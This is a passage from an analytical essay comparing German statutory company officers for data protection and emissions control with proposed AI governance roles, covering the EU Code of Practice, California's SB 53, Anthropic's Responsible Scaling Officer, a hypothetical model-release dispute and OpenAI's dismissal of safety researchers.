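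BvD, the professional association of German data protection officers, replied to the December decision within five days in *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025). It argued that firms would still have to document their processing, inform people about it and report breaches, but without an expert to help them. Management would bear full responsibility and end up paying lawyers for advice. BvD suggested that if politicians wanted to relieve firms, they should cut duplicate documentation and reporting.

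BvD is right on its main point that abolishing the DPO removes no duties from the GDPR, although its members have jobs to lose and it gives no figures for its prediction that data security will decline. A firm that processes little personal data might also manage well with occasional advice. Still, BvD's reply exposes a weakness in the case for company-wide duties. Leaving a company free to organise itself works only if someone there understands what the law requires, and legislators have been loosening the rules meant to ensure that. The EU weakened the literacy duty within eight months of Germany's decision to give up its wider DPO requirement.

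### Why a large AI developer may need several functions

Cost is a poor objection when the company spends billions of dollars on training models. The argument for such a company is about independence, and it draws on the three lines of defence, a model common in banking and insurance.

The first line consists of the people who create a risk and are therefore responsible for managing it, which in an AI company means the research and product teams. The second line, which includes the risk management and compliance departments, monitors and advises the first line and challenges its judgement. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors rather than to the executives it audits. A German company officer would belong to the second line, so a law that required only such an officer would let the company decide whether to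 have a third line.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he argued for the third line, internal audit. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and go undetected in a developer's tests, so executives may wrongly believe that their safety process works. The board usually learns about risk from these executives. Internal auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

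Schuett argues mainly from established practice in other industries, not from results at AI companies. An auditor without deep technical knowledge could confirm that a team followed every step of a test procedure and still miss that the test measured the wrong thing. The remedy is to hire auditors who understand model testing, but research teams want to hire the same people.

The EU has built much of this structure into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced of these models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories must define four responsibilities:

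- **Oversight** of risk management, for example by a risk committee of the board.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring**, by an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** that the process is adequate, from someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or another independent body.

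The examples describe one way to meet the commitment, and companies may use other arrangements that suit their structure. Smaller signatories can use simpler ones. The chapter also calls for giving the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. It counts the absence of retaliation against workers who report risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy risk culture. It has no equivalent to the German rule that an officer can be dismissed only for serious cause.

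### One release decision, from the research team to the board

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Under its safety framework, if a model can complete more than 20 of 100 difficult hacking tasks, the developer may release it only with filters that stop at least 99 of 100 misuse attempts.

The head of research is responsible for the risk. The research team tests the model, which completes 12 tasks, and the head of research proposes releasing it with the ordinary filters.

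The chief risk officer sees from the test set-up that the team gave the model only one attempt at each task, whereas a real attacker would try again. The risk officer's staff repeat the test with ten attempts per task, and the model completes 31 tasks. The head of research objects that the framework does not mention repeated attempts. The risk officer replies that the threshold should reflect what attackers can do, and advises against the release because the company's best filters stop only 96 of 100 attempts.

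The two cannot agree, so the chief executive has to decide. A competitor is about to launch, and the chief executive wants to go ahead. After two days of argument, the company postpones the release until the filters meet the standard.

Some weeks later, the internal audit team examines how the company made its last four release decisions. In three of them, the risk officer's staff received the test results less than two days before the planned launch, too late to repeat any tests. They caught the mistake this time only because an unrelated delay gave them an extra week. The head of internal audit, who does not repeat the tests or vote on the release, reports this to the board's risk committee without needing the chief executive's approval.

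The committee asks the chief executive to explain. It then requires the research team to hand over its results at least ten working days before any launch, and sets aside money for repeat tests. The company's own rules determine whether the committee could also have stopped a release.

A single AI officer could have done the risk officer's work, including the repeat test. The officer could also have complained about late results, but the board would have had only the officer's word against the head of research's. Audit gave the board a second account from someone with no stake in the dispute. If the chief executive had dismissed the risk officer for delaying the launch, audit could have reported that too, but nothing in the three lines model would have required the company to reinstate the officer.

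### California's law and Anthropic's voluntary officer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prescribes less structure than the Code. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law does not require a risk officer, an audit function or a board committee. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

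SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass their reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. SB 53 suits a company with dozens of safety staff because it protects everyone who does this work, whereas German law protects the holder of an office. But SB 53 only protects people for reporting danger, while the German dismissal protection applies whatever the dispute is about.

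Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further than SB 53 in one respect by creating a Responsible Scaling Officer. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy made this officer responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the company designed and implemented the policy well. The officer and the chief executive would both approve decisions to train or release models. The officer would also receive reports of possible breaches and notify the board of serious ones. This share in the release decision gave the officer more power than any German emissions control officer has.

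Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone that senior is hard to ignore. But the Code's example of a monitoring executive excludes people who run research, because they would be checking risks that their own work creates. Anthropic could keep its own officer and give the Code's monitoring role to someone else. Anthropic can also redefine the post, since it has revised its policy several times since 2024 and no law requires it to have a Responsible Scaling Officer.

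## What experience shows about whether such officers change decisions

German firms have had emissions control officers and data protection officers (DPOs) for about 50 years. Researchers have asked these officers about their work, and authorities have examined how firms treat them. But no study appears to have compared similar firms with and without an officer to see whether the officer changed what the firm did.

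Comparing firms with and without officers is difficult because the law requires officers where the risks are greatest. A chemical plant with an excellent officer will still pollute more than a bakery without one. A better test may soon be possible in Germany, which has just exempted many firms with 21 to 49 employees from appointing a workplace safety officer. If accidents rise at these firms but not at larger ones, that would suggest the officers had prevented some. The result would be less informative about emissions control officers, who have a much stronger position.

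### What environmental officers achieved

Eckard Rehbinder, who had helped write the 1972 proposal for a powerful environmental officer, assessed the law's effects in 1988. Renken reports that he was sure it had made firms organise their environmental protection, but concluded that it had not made them behave in a more environmentally friendly way.

The officers were most useful for checking that the firm complied with the law and its permits. Renken explains that the authority could shut down a plant that broke its permit conditions, so management had a reason to listen. Officers had much less success when they pressed for cleaner processes that no rule required. Rehbinder thought that firms saw environmental protection as an unproductive expense, and that the environment, unlike capital and labour, had nobody powerful inside the firm to represent it. The officers also ranked too low to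 take part in strategic decisions and had no power to decide anything themselves.

Many officers had meanwhile begun to represent the firm to the authorities, a task the law does not mention. In 1972 Rehbinder and his co-authors wanted officers to have this contact so that the authorities would learn more. But he found that in practice officers seemed to use it mainly to fend off the authorities' demands.

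The evidence behind this debate is thin. Ullmann surveyed company officers in the early 1980s, and BP's German subsidiary ran its own survey in 1986. Renken mentions both surveys but doesn't report how many people were questioned or what they were asked. Repenning, BP's environmental officer, used the company's survey to argue against giving officers more power, which industry also opposed. Everything Rehbinder reviewed predates the 1990 reform, which protected officers from dismissal and gave them a say in more decisions, so his verdict is about a weaker officer than today's.

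A later law dissertation, Knebusch's *Die umweltschutzsichernde Betriebs- und Unternehmensorganisation* (2003), was more favourable. It concluded that environmental officers had proved themselves and that most firms now accepted them. Knebusch pointed to the many training courses for officers but gave no figures on pollution. The dissertation therefore supports the first half of Rehbinder's verdict, that firms got organised, but is not evidence for or against the second half.

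Knebusch also disagreed with Rehbinder about rank, arguing that an adviser needs expertise and colleagues' trust more than a senior position, and that top management's own priorities matter most. Some large firms nevertheless gave environmental protection a high rank, including Roche and Schering, whose environmental reports for 1999 placed the responsible department directly under a board member. In smaller firms, managers often do the officer's job alongside their own. Knebusch warned that the officer's work suffers because employers judge these managers, and often pay them, by output and budgets.

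### What surveys and interviews say about DPOs

The evidence on data protection officers (DPOs) is newer and covers far more organisations. In 2023, 25 data protection authorities examined how organisations appoint and treat their DPOs. The European Data Protection Board, in which these authorities work together, combined the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs, and 17,490 replied.

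| What respondents reported | Median of the national results |
|---|---|
| The DPO works full time as DPO | 46% |
| Several organisations share the DPO | 34% |
| The DPO advises on data protection duties | 97% |
| The DPO monitors impact assessments | 70% (lowest country: 31%) |
| The DPO takes part in decisions about processing data | 17% |
| The DPO reports to top management once or twice a year | 46% |

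The GDPR requires DPOs to report directly to top management, but at least 30 percent of respondents in four countries said nobody expected their DPO to do so. Many authorities also found that DPOs had too little help, and several worried about outside DPOs with too many clients. One authority pointed out that a DPO whose budget depends on management may hesitate to criticise it.

Depending on the country, only zero to 4.35 percent of respondents reported that a DPO had been dismissed or otherwise penalised for doing the job. But 15,108 of the 17,490 replies came from organisations rather than DPOs, and an organisation is unlikely to tell its regulator that it has punished its DPO. The EDPB noticed that answers about compliance were generally more favourable in formal investigations than in anonymous mass surveys.

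The national samples also ranged from 10 replies to 10,257, and the medians give each country the same weight. The law firm A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024) says the EDPB found the results encouraging because most DPOs said they had the necessary skills and could act independently.

These figures describe the DPO's position but don't show what the organisations would have done without one. The American scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan addressed this question more directly in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed privacy officers in Germany, the United States, Britain, France and Spain. They found that privacy officers had the most influence on business decisions in Germany and the United States, while French and Spanish firms concentrated more on formal compliance.

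German law required most of these firms to have a data protection officer, but American law generally did not, so a statutory duty is not the only way to get a strong officer. American firms had other reasons to appoint one, including regulators and customers who punished privacy failures. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out officers with a reputation as leaders in their field, so their interviews are better evidence of what a good officer can achieve than of what a typical one does.

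### Independence in the courts

In 1987 the legal scholar Udo Steiner found almost no reported court decisions about environmental officers and inferred that there were few disputes to decide. Renken drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that Parliament would hardly have added special protection from dismissal in 1990 unless earlier conflicts had tended to end badly for the environment. The lack of lawsuits is consistent with both views, because officers who give in to their employers do not sue.

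DPOs have since taken two important cases to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Leistritz* (C-534/20), the court accepted Germany's stricter dismissal rule, reasoning that the GDPR protects a DPO's independence in performing the role and does not regulate the employment relationship as a whole. The firm said it was reorganising and wanted to outsource the DPO's work. Germany's rule makes a difference in such cases because it allows dismissal only for serious cause, and a reorganisation does not normally qualify.

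The second case, *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21), was about which other roles a DPO may hold. A chipmaker removed its DPO because he also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In February 2023 the court held that the two roles were not automatically incompatible. A conflict exists if the DPO's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, since a DPO must be able to criticise those decisions independently. National courts have to examine each case. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled for the firm, reasoning that the chair of a works council helps decide how the council uses employees' data.

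Many current DPOs could have a conflict of interest under that test. In seven countries, more than 20 percent of the EDPB's respondents said their DPO belonged to top management. Outside DPOs have conflicts too, for example when a law firm serves as a client's DPO and also defends the client in data protection cases.

German courts have been more lenient with environmental officers. Knebusch describes a November 2000 judgment in which the higher administrative court in Münster ruled that neither the operator nor a member of top management may be the emissions control officer. The court allowed a technical manager to hold the post while directing other staff, and accepted that conflicts might arise. A firm could probably make its head of data science its AI officer under the Münster rule, but not under the *X-FAB* rule if that person decides what the firm's AI systems are for and how they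 work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

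The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

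The three were researchers and held no statutory office, so rules like Germany's would have protected them only if the law had required OpenAI to appoint such officers and OpenAI had appointed them. OpenAI could then have dismissed them only on facts serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. A labour court could have examined what they disclosed, which rules applied and whether the company had accepted similar contacts before. They might still have lost, because a grave breach of confidentiality can justify such a dismissal.

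Part of the difference comes from general employment law. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. In Germany, most employees with more than six months' service in firms with more than ten staff can make the employer justify a dismissal in court. Officer status makes dismissal harder still and rules out most dismissals for business reasons.

The contact with METR would be harder to protect, because METR is a private organisation and even a DPO's right to consult the authority would not cover it. If lawmakers wanted an AI officer to be free to talk to outside evaluators, they would have to say so in the law and specify what the officer may disclose. Protecting one officer would also do little to reduce the fear the three describe, since most people who work on safety at a large developer would not be the officer.

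### Adviser or enforcer

Protection keeps officers in their jobs but gives them no power over what the firm does. Before the 1990 reform, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, wanted officers to have the power to prevent or end serious violations. The states enforce environmental law, and their inspectors could then concentrate increasingly on checking the firms' own officers.

The radiation protection officer was the model. Caspar explains that, under the rules then in force, this officer had to make sure the firm acted at once if radiation endangered life, health or valuable property, and had the power to enforce the necessary measures. Knebusch adds that the officer often directs the work with radiation and shares legal responsibility for it with the operator. If the shielding around a hospital's radiation source fails, the officer can have the machine switched off, but an emissions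 control officer who finds a broken filter has no such power.

Industry replied that officers depend on trust. Johann, who was both a director of the industrial group Mannesmann and its officer for emissions and waste, argued that a firm would lose confidence in an officer who acted for the authorities, and that its engineers would stop mentioning problems that might lead to a shutdown. Steiner went further and argued that any new power that put this trust at risk would make officers less effective. The federal government took the same view and rejected the Bundesrat's proposal.

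The professors who drafted an environmental code at the time, Rehbinder among them, largely sided with the Bundesrat. Their officer would have decided only on legal violations and dangers, and advised on everything else. They conceded that stronger powers could lead people to trust an officer somewhat less, but said that experience with radiation protection officers suggested otherwise. Renken does not say what that experience was. Still, the professors could point to an officer who already had such powers, while industry was making a prediction.

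Höhn made a better objection to giving officers decision powers in a report for the metalworkers' union IG Metall, arguing that people cannot independently check their own decisions and that an officer who shares in decisions becomes the employer's accomplice. The commission that produced another draft code in 1998 dropped the decision powers for a similar reason. It argued that an officer who gave orders could not also serve as an internal auditor under the EU's voluntary environmental audit scheme.

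The *X-FAB* judgment is based on the same principle. But the principle leaves room for a narrow emergency power, because stopping a dangerous process for a day is different from deciding how to run it. Neither draft code became law, and the hazardous incident officer still has such a power only if the operator grants it.

### Why Germany rejected a single responsible executive

The Bundesrat also proposed requiring every operator of a plant that needs a permit to name an environmental executive (*Umweltbevollmächtigter*) within top management. This person would be responsible for complying with the Act and ensuring that the company officers could do their work. The Bundesrat reasoned that firms usually broke the rules because of poor organisation rather than bad intentions, and that an adviser below top management could not fix this.

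The federal government agreed that organisation mattered but rejected making one executive answer for the environment, arguing that the other directors would then feel less responsible. Instead, the 1990 reform introduced what is now § 52b of the Federal Immission Control Act, which requires a company with several directors to tell the authority which of them looks after the operator's duties. All the directors remain jointly responsible. Every operator of a plant that needs a permit must also explain how it ensures the plant complies with the rules.

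The law leaves the organisation to the firm. According to Knebusch, a company may name one director, several or the whole board, as long as it is clear who does what. Knebusch expected a named director to take the duty more seriously because he or she risked personal criminal liability. The practical results seem to have been modest. Renken called the provision a first, timid step and doubted that it would improve self-monitoring. Nine years later, Knebusch contrasted it with the company officers, whom firms had made an active part of their practice.

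### What carries over to AI

The argument about the single executive applies as much to the AI officer in Lord Holmes's bill as to officers at polluting plants. A notification duty would leave the whole board responsible, and it would work as well for a bank's credit-scoring system as for a chemical plant.

Industry's point about trust also applies to AI officers, perhaps more strongly. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions without anyone's help, but an AI officer often has to rely on engineers to explain which data they used, which tests they ran and which results they left out. Engineers may say less if they expect the officer to block their project. Rehbinder's observations about money and rank also apply, since an AI officer who learns of a product after the board has approved it is in no better position than the environmental officers of the 1980s.

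A power to stop violations is harder to transfer to AI officers because it needs a clear limit. If a permit allows a plant to emit 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of exhaust air, a reading of 35 is a violation no matter who measures it. The AI Act sets no comparable figure for how much more often a CV-ranking system may wrongly reject women than men. A developer can set its own limits for dangerous capabilities, but the result then depends on how it runs the test. An officer who ordered a halt would therefore often have to defend a judgement.

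Plants also change slowly. The officer's right to be heard on an investment beforehand works because the firm needs time to plan, finance and build a new production line. A software vendor can change an AI system overnight, long after the officer approved the purchase. But an AI system that runs on the company's own servers can usually be switched off faster than a chemical plant can be shut down, so an emergency power to do so is more practical. That power would be useless for a model that the developer has already released for anyone to download.

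Environmental officers were most effective where an authority enforced the rules and could close the plant. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so an AI officer cannot yet warn management that it is breaching them. After that, such warnings will be more effective if the authorities employ people who can examine an AI system as competently as an environmental inspector examines a filter.
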